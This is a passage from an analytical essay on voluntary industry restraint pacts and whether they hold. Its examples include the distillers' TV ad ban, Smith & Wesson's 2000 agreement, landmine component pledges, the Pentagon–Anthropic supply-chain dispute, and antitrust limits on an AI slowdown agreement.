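The other distillers could have punished Seagram only by advertising too, which most of them now wanted to do. When advertising just moves drinkers from one whisky to another, its effects largely cancel out, so distillers save money if they all abstain. Advertising becomes more profitable for them as a group if it could also win drinkers back from beer. Once they would all earn more by advertising than by abstaining, the first firm to leave the pact benefits the others.

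### The networks keep refusing

Spirits commercials stayed off national television after the ban ended. ABC, CBS and Fox announced that they would refuse them. NBC told the Associated Press that it was also refusing them (*Liquor Industry Falls Off Wagon*, The Spokesman-Review), but Regulation reported that NBC advised its stations against accepting them. Most of the big cable channels also refused.

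The networks had a financial reason to refuse liquor commercials. Brewers had spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, and a public outcry over whisky might have led to restrictions on beer commercials too. Robert Johnson, who ran the cable channel Black Entertainment Television, suggested that the networks also feared Reed Hundt, the FCC chairman. Hundt strongly opposed liquor commercials, and the FCC was deciding whether to charge broadcasters for new digital channels. Johnson's channel accepted liquor commercials, so he had a reason to make his competitors' refusal look selfish. The FCC gave broadcasters the digital channels for free in April 1997, yet the Los Angeles Times (1998) found all four networks still refusing liquor commercials a year later. Fear of Hundt may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

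NBC changed its policy on liquor advertising in December 2001, after making a deal with Diageo, the British company that owned Smirnoff vodka. It set 19 rules, including that commercials could run only after 9 p.m. and that actors had to be at least 30. For the first four months, the commercials would carry only warnings against alcohol abuse. NBC abandoned the plan in March 2002, before ordinary liquor advertising had begun. The commerce committees of both houses of Congress had asked it to reconsider or explain itself at hearings, according to *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2002).

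### From a small test to a general exit

Exits like Ford's and Seagram's tend to begin when a competitor that is not holding back gains customers. That competitor may be an outsider, as the brewers were, or a member that cheats more successfully than the rest, as GM did. A member that is losing then tries a breach small enough to abandon if it goes badly. If nobody punishes the breach, it grows and others copy it. The first to leave may not always be the member that loses most. Ford's defeats were obvious. Seagram sold a lot of whisky, the type of spirit in steepest decline, but it may simply have been bolder than other distillers.

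NBC tried the same kind of cautious test as Seagram and failed, because Congress pressured it within three months. A hearing would have embarrassed a company that depended on federal broadcasting licences and beer advertising, so the committees did not have to pass a law that the courts might strike down. A pact may therefore be easiest to save at the first small breach, before other firms have made their own plans.

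The distillers' television ban lasted 48 years and the racing ban five. One reason is that a distiller could not hide a broadcast commercial, while a carmaker could pass parts to a private team and deny involvement. The losses from restraint also became visible much faster in racing. Ford could count its defeats every week, but spirits lost an average of only 0.6 percentage points of market share a year. Spirits sales did not peak until 1979, more than four decades after the radio ban began, so for most of its life the pact did not seem to be doing its members much harm, which is probably the main reason it lasted.

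The networks' long-standing refusal to carry liquor ads, once part of a shared broadcasters' code, presumably helped as well, because a distiller that broke the ban could not reach a national audience. But the formula suggests that gatekeepers do less to hold a pact together than one might expect. Suppose they block four-fifths of what firms could gain or lose by breaking the pact. With the original figures of D = 15, C = 10 and P = 6, a lone defector now earns 11, and firms in an open race earn 9.2 each. The fraction is (11 − 10)/(11 − 9.2), or 0.556, as before. Gatekeepers make cheating less profitable, but firms also lose less in a race, so the threat of a race deters them less.

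Gatekeepers do more to help a pact hold if breaking it has a fixed cost. If a public outcry costs a defector 1 per period, it cancels the entire gain of a firm that can advertise only on small stations, but only a fifth of the gain of one that can advertise nationwide. Gatekeepers also limit the losses after a pact fails. In this example, a collapse costs each firm 0.8 per period with gatekeepers, compared with 4 without them.

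The networks kept spirits advertising off most national television for more than five years after the distillers ended their own ban, but they could not stop other outlets from accepting it. DISCUS told Broadcasting & Cable (*Does TV need a nip?*) that about 200 local television stations, 2,000 radio stations and 200 cable systems had run liquor advertising since 1996. AI companies depend on other firms for chips and computing power, and those firms, like broadcasters, would lose sales by refusing a customer.

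Gatekeepers also have their own aims. A week after Ford left the racing pact, NASCAR's president, Bill France, announced a limit of 7 litres on engine size, just large enough for the biggest engine then racing. He later banned Chrysler's new engine because, according to Time's *Auto Racing*, he thought "somebody besides a factory" should be able to compete. His rules protected close racing but did not slow the cars Detroit sold to the public. The television networks, which were supposedly protecting young viewers from whisky advertising, kept showing them beer commercials.

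## When buyers want what the cap withholds: arms makers and government suppliers

BMW lost a sale when a driver who wanted to go faster than 250 km/h bought a Porsche instead, but nobody tried to ruin BMW for limiting its cars. By contrast, American gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000 after it promised the government that it would make its guns safer and restrict how dealers sold them. Within 14 months, its owner had sold the company for a fraction of what it had paid.

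Retaliation like this can cost a firm more than the sales it gives up under a cap, because angry customers also stop buying products the cap does not affect. A firm is especially exposed if its main customer is a government, which can use the law against a supplier as well as take its business elsewhere.

### Black Talon and the Smith & Wesson agreement

Winchester gave up much less than Smith & Wesson when it restricted its Black Talon handgun bullet, which opened into sharp barbs on impact. In November 1993 it stopped selling the bullet to the public but kept supplying the police. Winchester said the controversy "threatens the good name of Winchester" (Los Angeles Times, *Company to Sell Splaying Bullets Only to Officers*). The Los Angeles Times (1994) attributed the decision to heavy political pressure.

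Black Talon had been available to private buyers for less than two years, according to Gun Digest's *Black Talon*, and they still had alternatives. The magazine recommends a rival expanding bullet, Remington's Golden Saber, as one of the best for self-defence. Winchester's customers could easily replace the brand it had withdrawn, which may be why they do not seem to have punished the company on anything like the same scale.

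Smith & Wesson, then the country's largest gun maker, was facing more than 30 lawsuits, many from cities seeking compensation for gun violence. The federal housing department (HUD) was threatening to file another on behalf of public housing authorities. The Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement* describes how the company's chief executive, Ed Shultz, negotiated with officials in secret, often at airports. The two sides announced a deal on 17 March 2000.

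HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury* summarises the terms. Every handgun would have a lock and a hidden second serial number, and new designs would not accept large magazines. The company would spend 2 per cent of its firearms revenue developing a "smart gun" that only an authorised user could fire. Its dealers would have to make buyers pass a safety course and wait until their background check was complete, however long it took. A five-member commission, with only one member chosen by manufacturers, would oversee the agreement, and the courts could enforce it. On paper, this enforcement was far stronger than what American carmakers or distillers had accepted.

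The agreement allowed police forces and the military exceptions to the design rules if they certified a need. Winchester had also kept selling Black Talon to the police. In both cases, officials wanted limits on weapons sold to the public but not necessarily on the government's own.

Two clauses depended on what other gun makers did. Smith & Wesson had to put smart-gun technology into its new models within three years, but into every new gun only if the top eight manufacturers agreed. If other makers accepted stricter terms, Smith & Wesson would have to match them once the participating firms together accounted for at least half of American handgun sales. These clauses kept the company from bearing some of the heaviest costs alone, but they could not protect it from customers who objected to the deal itself.

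Smith & Wesson's deal with the government angered the company's customers without satisfying all supporters of gun control. NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), a statement from the National Rifle Association, called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest". According to Handloader's *Smith & Wesson*, some dealers dropped the company's guns because they did not want a manufacturer telling them how to run their shops. The company later said that the safety-training requirement covered only its own products. The Violence Policy Center, which favours gun control, called the settlement a sham in *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* and pointed out that the company was already supplying trigger locks.

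The Smoking Gun says that Smith & Wesson's sales fell by nearly 40 per cent in the following year, while HeraldNet's *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* says they fell by roughly half. The boycott was not the only cause. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported that handgun sales were falling nationwide, perhaps because crime had dropped, and that one of Georgia's biggest gun shops was selling about 20 per cent less than a year earlier. If that shop was typical, the boycott cost Smith & Wesson between a quarter and three-eighths of the sales it would otherwise have made.

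Shultz had lost his job by September 2000. In May 2001 the company's British owner, Tomkins, sold it to Saf-T-Hammer, a maker of gun locks with five employees. Popular accounts give the price as $15 million, compared with the more than $100 million Tomkins paid in 1987. Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), its annual report, shows that the buyer also guaranteed a $30 million debt that Smith & Wesson owed Tomkins, so Tomkins stood to recover about $45 million.

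The Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, abandoned the agreement, and nobody ever enforced it. Smith & Wesson did not get all the legal protection it had hoped for, since its 2002 report still listed lawsuits by New York, Cincinnati and St Louis. Work on the smart gun continued, largely because the government was paying for it. Federal grants covered $1.3 million of the $1.9 million the company spent developing new products that year.

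### Why no other gun maker signed

Glock came closest to joining. Its general counsel, Paul Jannuzzo, attended some of the secret talks, but he did not believe smart guns were feasible, and Glock dropped out in early March. After the announcement, the company considered signing to avoid losing police contracts, but refused within days.

Officials had tried to use those contracts to persuade gun makers to sign. According to Hausman in Small Arms Review, 28 cities and counties promised to favour makers that accepted the code of conduct. This might have offset the boycott, because police forces buy many guns. But the NRA's lobbying arm warned in a published reply to New York's attorney general that such favouritism could violate competitive bidding laws (NRA-ILA, 2000), and seven makers of police guns joined the industry's trade body in suing the officials involved. The promised contracts were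 uncertain, while the boycott was already happening.

The other makers had a better option, which was to wait for the coming presidential election. Andrew Cuomo, who led the negotiations as housing secretary, later wrote that these companies expected George W. Bush to give them immunity from the lawsuits, and he paraphrased their attitude as "We can wait this out."

Suppose, with invented figures, that a gun maker earns 10 a year before legal costs and that lawsuits cost it 4. If it fights them, it earns 6. If it signs, the lawsuits end but a boycott takes 30 per cent of its profit, leaving 7, so signing is more profitable. Now suppose there is an even chance that the next president will end the lawsuits. A firm that waits can expect to earn 8, and it can still sign later if the lawsuits continue. Police contracts worth 2 a year would make signing the better choice again, but only if the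 firm believed it would get them.

The gun makers were right to expect the threat of lawsuits to pass. By 2000, thirteen states had already barred cities from suing them, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry broad protection. Firms have little reason to restrain themselves in response to a regulatory threat if they expect to outlast the officials making it.

Smith & Wesson's competitors may also have helped punish it. *Gun Industry Punishment Probe Grows*, a news story reposted on a gun forum, says several state attorneys general were investigating reports of communication between companies, including talk of keeping Smith & Wesson's advertisements out of magazines. Competitors who organise a boycott may break competition law, although customers are generally free to boycott a firm.

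### Landmine parts

A campaign to stop American companies from supplying parts for antipersonnel mines had more success. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) identified 47 companies that had helped to make these mines, their components or their delivery systems. Human Rights Watch had written to each one, asking it to renounce future involvement and warning of a campaign to stigmatise producers. Seventeen agreed, 17 refused and 13 did not reply in writing.

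Motorola was the first of the companies to make a pledge. A film shot in 1995 had shown a guerrilla in Cambodia opening a Chinese-made mine with a Motorola chip inside. In July 1996 the company promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts for antipersonnel mines, and it sent its subsidiaries a 40-page manual. Unlike Smith & Wesson, Motorola had followers. Many of the other companies copied the wording of its promise, which they could keep at little cost.

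For most of these companies, the promise cost almost nothing. Human Rights Watch did not think mines provided a significant part of any American company's income, and the Pentagon had no plans to buy more antipersonnel mines before 2005. Alliant Techsystems had won $336 million in contracts for antipersonnel and anti-tank mines between 1985 and 1995. It refused to make the promise, arguing that its mines, which destroy themselves after a set time, had not contributed to the world's landmine problem.

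Even some companies with little to lose would not formally renounce mines. Raytheon had sold the business that once supplied transistors for them, but said it did not generally make formal renunciations. AAI, a Maryland defence contractor, first said it had no intention of making mines, then asked Human Rights Watch not to list it among the companies renouncing them. Neither company mentioned the Pentagon, but a defence contractor has an obvious reason not to criticise its main customer's weapons in public.

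The promises were also hard to check. Vishay, which makes standard electronic components, said it often sold through distributors and did not know where its parts ended up. A company that promises not to "knowingly" supply mine makers can keep that promise even if its parts reach them.

By the end of 1997, the number of companies renouncing mines had risen to 19. In April 2000, Human Rights Watch wrote to 27 companies that had not renounced them, and only one, Quantic Industries, changed its position, according to the organisation's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*. Quantic had earlier replied that decisions about mines were political and wished the campaigners success with public officials.

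Quantic had a point, because an army that loses one supplier can usually find another, but a treaty can stop the army from ordering the weapon. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. By September 2000, 139 had signed it and 107 had ratified it, according to Carnegie (2000).

The United States did not sign, after the other participants rejected five amendments it proposed (Institute for Policy Studies). But it had stopped producing antipersonnel mines in 1996. Multinational Monitor attributed this to full stockpiles, so the companies' promises probably had little to do with it.

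The treaty now binds 162 countries, but it has weakened where governments want mines again, because a treaty removes demand only while its members think they can do without the weapon. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left, citing regional security. Ukraine has said it is suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension, and Russia never joined. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025.

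### Face recognition, armed robots and Google's weapons pledge

Three large technology companies withheld face recognition from the American police within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its product, Rekognition. Microsoft said that it did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not do so until a national law regulated it.

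None of them gave up much. Microsoft had no such sales to stop, and face recognition was a tiny part of IBM's and Amazon's business. Police forces could still buy from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, or from Clearview AI, a start-up that had collected billions of photographs from the internet. Clearview's chief executive responded to the pauses by saying his company would stay in the market. By 2022 the company claimed more than 3,100 American agencies as users.

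Amazon and Microsoft had asked Congress for rules, which would have covered Clearview too. Congress had passed none by May 2021, when Amazon extended its pause indefinitely. The pauses protected the companies from blame for wrongful arrests, and Amazon's pause made at least one sheriff's office in Oregon stop using Rekognition. But the pauses had much less effect on whether the police could get face recognition at all.

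IBM's promise also left room for other government work. In 2023 it won a contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that was due to include face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and would not carry out mass surveillance.

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' plans for the robots where possible. They stated that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

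Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells four-legged robots to the military, did not sign. A year earlier, a gun maker had displayed a Ghost Robotics robot with a rifle on top. In 2024 LIG Nex1, a South Korean arms manufacturer, bought a majority stake in Ghost Robotics. Armies that want armed robots therefore already have a supplier that did not sign.

The pledge has no inspectors, and its signatories cannot easily control a robot after selling it. In 2024 the Chinese army exercised with rifle-carrying robots that looked like those of Unitree, a Chinese signatory. Unitree said it did not sell to the military, but the robots could still have been its own, since anyone can buy one and attach a gun to it. None of the six companies appears to have publicly withdrawn from the pledge, but keeping it loses them little revenue as long as most of their sales are to factories, warehouses and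 laboratories.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, including the software company Palantir. In February 2025, Google removed the promise from its published principles. Two of its executives argued in a blog post that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

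Five months later, Google won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did three other AI companies. There is no evidence that Google had to drop the promise to get it. But by 2025 Google stood to lose more business by keeping the promise, because the Pentagon was buying far more AI and Google's competitors were willing to sell it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, received one of the other $200 million contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, says the company loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic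 three days to accept the language, and it refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its products removed within 180 days. The restrictions also apply to defence contractors that use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

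The Pentagon found another supplier on the night of Trump's order, when OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said that its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so it was not simply selling what Anthropic had refused to sell. Gun owners had shown no enthusiasm for Smith & Wesson's safety measures, but some consumers rewarded Anthropic, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

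*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) sympathetically presents the government's central argument that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. The law already limits what the armed forces may do, and a commander has good reason to worry about software whose maker might object in the middle of an operation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that the court had accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

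Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In its later petition for a rehearing, the company said that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the petition and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026).

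The government's argument gives the Pentagon a strong reason to buy from another supplier but a weaker one to restrict other companies' use of Claude, although a contractor's software can also affect military operations. Anthropic had stated its limits in its contract, so the Pentagon knew about them before it started using Claude. If limits that a supplier has openly stated can count as a security risk, an AI company thinking of joining a cap has to consider that the government might restrict other companies' use of its product, as well as the contracts it might lose.

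The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found a parallel designation under a different law unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, holding that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

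## Whether competition law allows a cap

Anthropic acted alone when it set its limits on military use. Competitors that agree on a limit also risk breaking competition law, which can force them to abandon a cap they would all have been content to keep.

The law can weaken a cap even before a court rules on it. Members cannot sue each other for breaking an illegal contract, so they have to punish cheats themselves. The risk of fines and damages also makes keeping the cap less profitable. In the starting case (D = 15, C = 10, P = 6, d = 0.9), suppose this risk costs each member 1 per period, and a member can escape it by leaving the pact and confessing. Profit under the cap falls to 9, the fraction rises from 0.556 to 0.667, and rivals must answer a defection within three periods instead of five. If the risk costs 4 per period, members earn no more than they would in a race and have no reason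 to keep the cap. American and European competition authorities encourage such defection by offering leniency to the first member that reports a cartel.

### When safety counts as a defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so a plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the firms cannot defend it as reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. The plaintiff has to show harm in a particular market. The firms can then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

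Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development as such an agreement, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. A performance cap is a less obvious case. Firms under a cap can still sell as many cars or subscriptions as they like, but each customer gets a worse product than competition would have provided.

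The Supreme Court dealt with safety most directly in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition was bad for the public, even if they sincerely believed it.

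A safety argument can still succeed if the agreement's safety benefit also increases competition. Suppose hospitals refuse to buy any AI model because they cannot tell which ones are safe. If AI companies agree on a common safety test, hospitals can compare models and may start buying them, so the agreement creates competition. An agreement not to release more capable models until next year does not create competition in this way.

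Courts also use the rule of reason when a product could not exist without some agreement. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied it to a limit on how many college football games could be shown on television, because teams have to agree on rules to play each other, but still struck the limit down. AI companies would struggle even to get the rule of reason applied on this ground, since each can build a model without its rivals' help.

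Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies than to engineers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider that a lawsuit could last years and that a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses.

European law makes it easier to justify an agreement by its wider benefits. A restrictive agreement can be lawful if it improves products or promotes technical progress, passes a fair share of the benefit to consumers, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement between washing-machine makers to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. The Commission expected buyers to recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and also counted the reduction in pollution as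 a benefit.

The Dutch competition authority took a less favorable view in 2015 of a plan to remove the cheapest chicken from supermarkets for the sake of animal welfare. It estimated that shoppers valued the improvements at €0.82 a kilogram, while the cost would be €1.46. An AI company defending a cap in Europe might similarly have to estimate the monetary value of the safety its customers would gain. A performance cap also differs from both pacts because it removes the best products from sale rather than the worst.

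### The broadcasters' code

The code that once kept liquor commercials off American television also limited total advertising time. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade body, introduced it in 1952. By the late 1970s it allowed network stations 9½ minutes an hour of commercials and other non-programme material in prime time, and 16 minutes at most other times. Most commercial stations subscribed, which let them display a Seal of Good Practice. The NAB monitored subscribers, but its only penalty was to withdraw the seal. In 1959 a number of stations lost the seal or gave it up because they advertised a haemorrhoid remedy.

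The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the code made advertising time scarce and therefore more expensive. At 9½ minutes an hour, a station had room for at most 19 half-minute commercials. Viewers may have welcomed the limit, but the stations' paying customers were advertisers.

In March 1982 Judge Harold Greene ruled that one of the code's lesser rules was illegal per se. The rule generally prevented an advertiser from promoting two separate products in a commercial shorter than a minute, so a company that could have fitted both into 30 seconds had to buy more time than it needed. Greene thought that deciding whether the limits on minutes of advertising were legal required a trial.

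That trial never took place. The NAB suspended its advertising rules and agreed to give them up in a settlement later that year. It then scrapped the rest of the code, including its programme standards, which the government had not challenged. An association facing legal costs may give up far more than a court has ordered.

Other parts of the government had supported the limits. In 1963 the Federal Communications Commission proposed making the NAB's advertising limits compulsory for every station, but it gave up after opposition in Congress. If it had succeeded, stations would have been obeying a regulation rather than an industry agreement. Congress eventually set compulsory limits for children's programmes in a 1990 law, which allows 10½ minutes of commercials an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays.

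### Smog controls

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the body behind the racing resolution. It accused them of agreeing since 1953 not to compete in developing and fitting devices that reduce air pollution. They had shared their patents with each other and, according to the government, had promised to introduce new devices only on dates they all accepted.

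In its complaint, the government said, for example, that the companies could have fitted a device nationwide on 1962 models that returned leaking crankcase gases to the engine instead of releasing them into the air, but agreed to wait until 1963. It also said they had agreed to tell California that they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers installed exhaust controls on 1966 models.

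The companies presented their patent-sharing arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, and such sharing can speed up research. They settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement banned any agreement to hold back pollution controls and required the companies to license their existing patents without royalties. It also restricted joint statements to regulators about pollution standards.

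Few drivers would have paid much extra for a cleaner exhaust, because the benefit went mostly to other people. The pact probably helped the carmakers more through its effect on regulators. If one company had fitted a device early, it would have shown that the others could too, and California could then have required the device. If the complaint was right, the American carmakers made a strict law seem impossible, whereas BMW may have limited its cars to make one seem unnecessary. Congress still ordered cuts of about 90 per cent in the main exhaust pollutants in 1970.

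### Diesel exhaust and recycling claims

The European Commission found a similar agreement among some of the companies that had kept the 250 km/h limit. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, the maker of Mercedes, between 2009 and 2014. All three sold diesel cars that cleaned their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue removes more nitrogen oxides, but it requires either a bigger tank, which takes up space, or more frequent refills, which drivers dislike. The companies agreed on tank sizes and average AdBlue consumption.

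The cars could meet the legal limit under this agreement, but the companies broke competition law by assuring each other that none would do better. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, without any price-fixing or division of markets, so the Commission reduced the fines.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The Commission also told the companies which of their joint work was acceptable. They could standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss the quality of the liquid and develop a software platform for dosing it, none of which stopped a company from making a cleaner car.

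In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association €458 million for agreements on recycling old cars. Under the agreements, which lasted from 2002 to 2017, the carmakers would neither pay the firms that dismantle cars nor advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material a new one contained. Mercedes-Benz again escaped a fine by reporting the others.

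Like the Japanese horsepower limit, the advertising agreement restricted what companies said about their cars, not how they built them. The Commission objected that buyers could not consider recycling if nobody told them about it, and that makers therefore had less reason to exceed the legal minimum. An agreement between AI companies not to publish scores above a certain level could face the same objection.

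### Which caps regulators attack

| Agreement | What it held back | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| German cars, 250 km/h | Speed few drivers could use | No known case |
| Personal watercraft, 65 mph | Speed linked to accidents | The Coast Guard accepted it in place of a rule |
| Television code | Advertising time | American suit, settled in 1982 |
| Smog controls | Cleaner exhaust | American suit, settled in 1969 |
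| Diesel cars | Cleaner exhaust | €875 million in fines |
| Vehicle recycling | Information about recycling | €458 million in fines, partly for other conduct |

Regulators have objected most strongly when firms held back something the public wanted more of. They left the voluntary speed limits on cars alone and sometimes encouraged them, even though buyers prefer faster cars. Britain's monopolies commission also tolerated the 1,000-hour limit on light bulb life because it thought the limit was a reasonable compromise for customers.

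The television code is an exception to this pattern, because the Justice Department challenged it on behalf of advertisers even though most viewers did not want more commercials. The pattern may also have another explanation. Both European cases depended on a member confessing, and perhaps nobody had a strong reason to report the 250 km/h limit, which may never have been a formal agreement.

An AI cap would hold back something that customers pay for and many other people fear. When carmakers held back smog controls, they harmed people who breathed the air. Supporters of an AI cap think it would benefit outsiders, so they see it as more like the limit on jet skis. A regulator who agrees might decide not to sue, but under American law customers could still do so.

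### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. Six days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together. The subscribers want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They say that an agreement to improve these products more slowly makes a subscription worth less.

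The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* are asking for triple damages and a court order against the alleged pact. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the approving replies from other companies' leaders as acceptance.

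Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* real safety concerns would not justify an agreement to restrain competition.

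The plaintiffs must describe facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand internal documents. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, since each may have reached the same decision alone. The confirmed talks help the plaintiffs. According to Hetzscholdt (2026) in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, a newsletter article written by ChatGPT, the complaint also alleges that a working group had existed since July. But companies can meet to discuss security incidents or testing methods without promising to slow down, and an executive who praises a rival's essay has not necessarily agreed to anything. The evidence against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because OpenAI's statement about the talks did not include it.

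Harm may be harder to prove than agreement. Even if a court treated the pact as illegal per se, subscribers could recover damages only for their own losses. They would have to show how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the pact and how much less the actual product was worth. The alleged agreement was less than a week old when they sued, and new models can be late for many reasons. An order to end the pact would be easier to get, because threatened harm to them would be enough.

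The possible damages are still large enough to worry a company. To take an invented example, if a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 per cent less, each subscriber would lose $1 a month, which the court would triple to $3. For 10 million subscribers, the damages would total $360 million over a year. A losing defendant can also be liable for the whole amount, including its rivals' share.

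By early December 2026 there seemed to be no reported ruling on whether the case could go ahead. It may fail, but it has already shown that a company's public announcement that it will hold back can serve as evidence of a conspiracy. Such announcements also reassure the other companies, each of which needs to know that its rivals will hold back before it does so itself. The motorcycle makers avoided this problem by putting almost nothing in writing, but as a result nobody can be sure what they agreed.

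### Should Congress grant an exemption?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a passage the Associated Press quoted, he suggested that officials could mediate talks "or at least enable" them. A waiver for talks would protect companies while they discussed a cap, but it would not protect them once they had agreed on one.

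*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had secured a narrow exemption from competition law in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. But no exemption had become law when the subscribers sued in September, and other politicians were hostile to the idea. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of competition law.

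Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

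Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Companies that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices or customers. A joint slowdown would also save them a lot of money on chips and research, so they could profit from it even if it made nobody safer. One of the competition lawyers and economists polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

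The charge that leading companies want a cap to shut out competitors is less convincing if the cap is purely voluntary. If the leaders slow down and a newcomer does not, the newcomer catches up, much as Porsche profited from BMW's limiter. The leaders would be safer from competition if the government also imposed rules that a small company could not afford to follow, so Ferguson's suspicion of companies that ask for both a cap and regulation has some basis.

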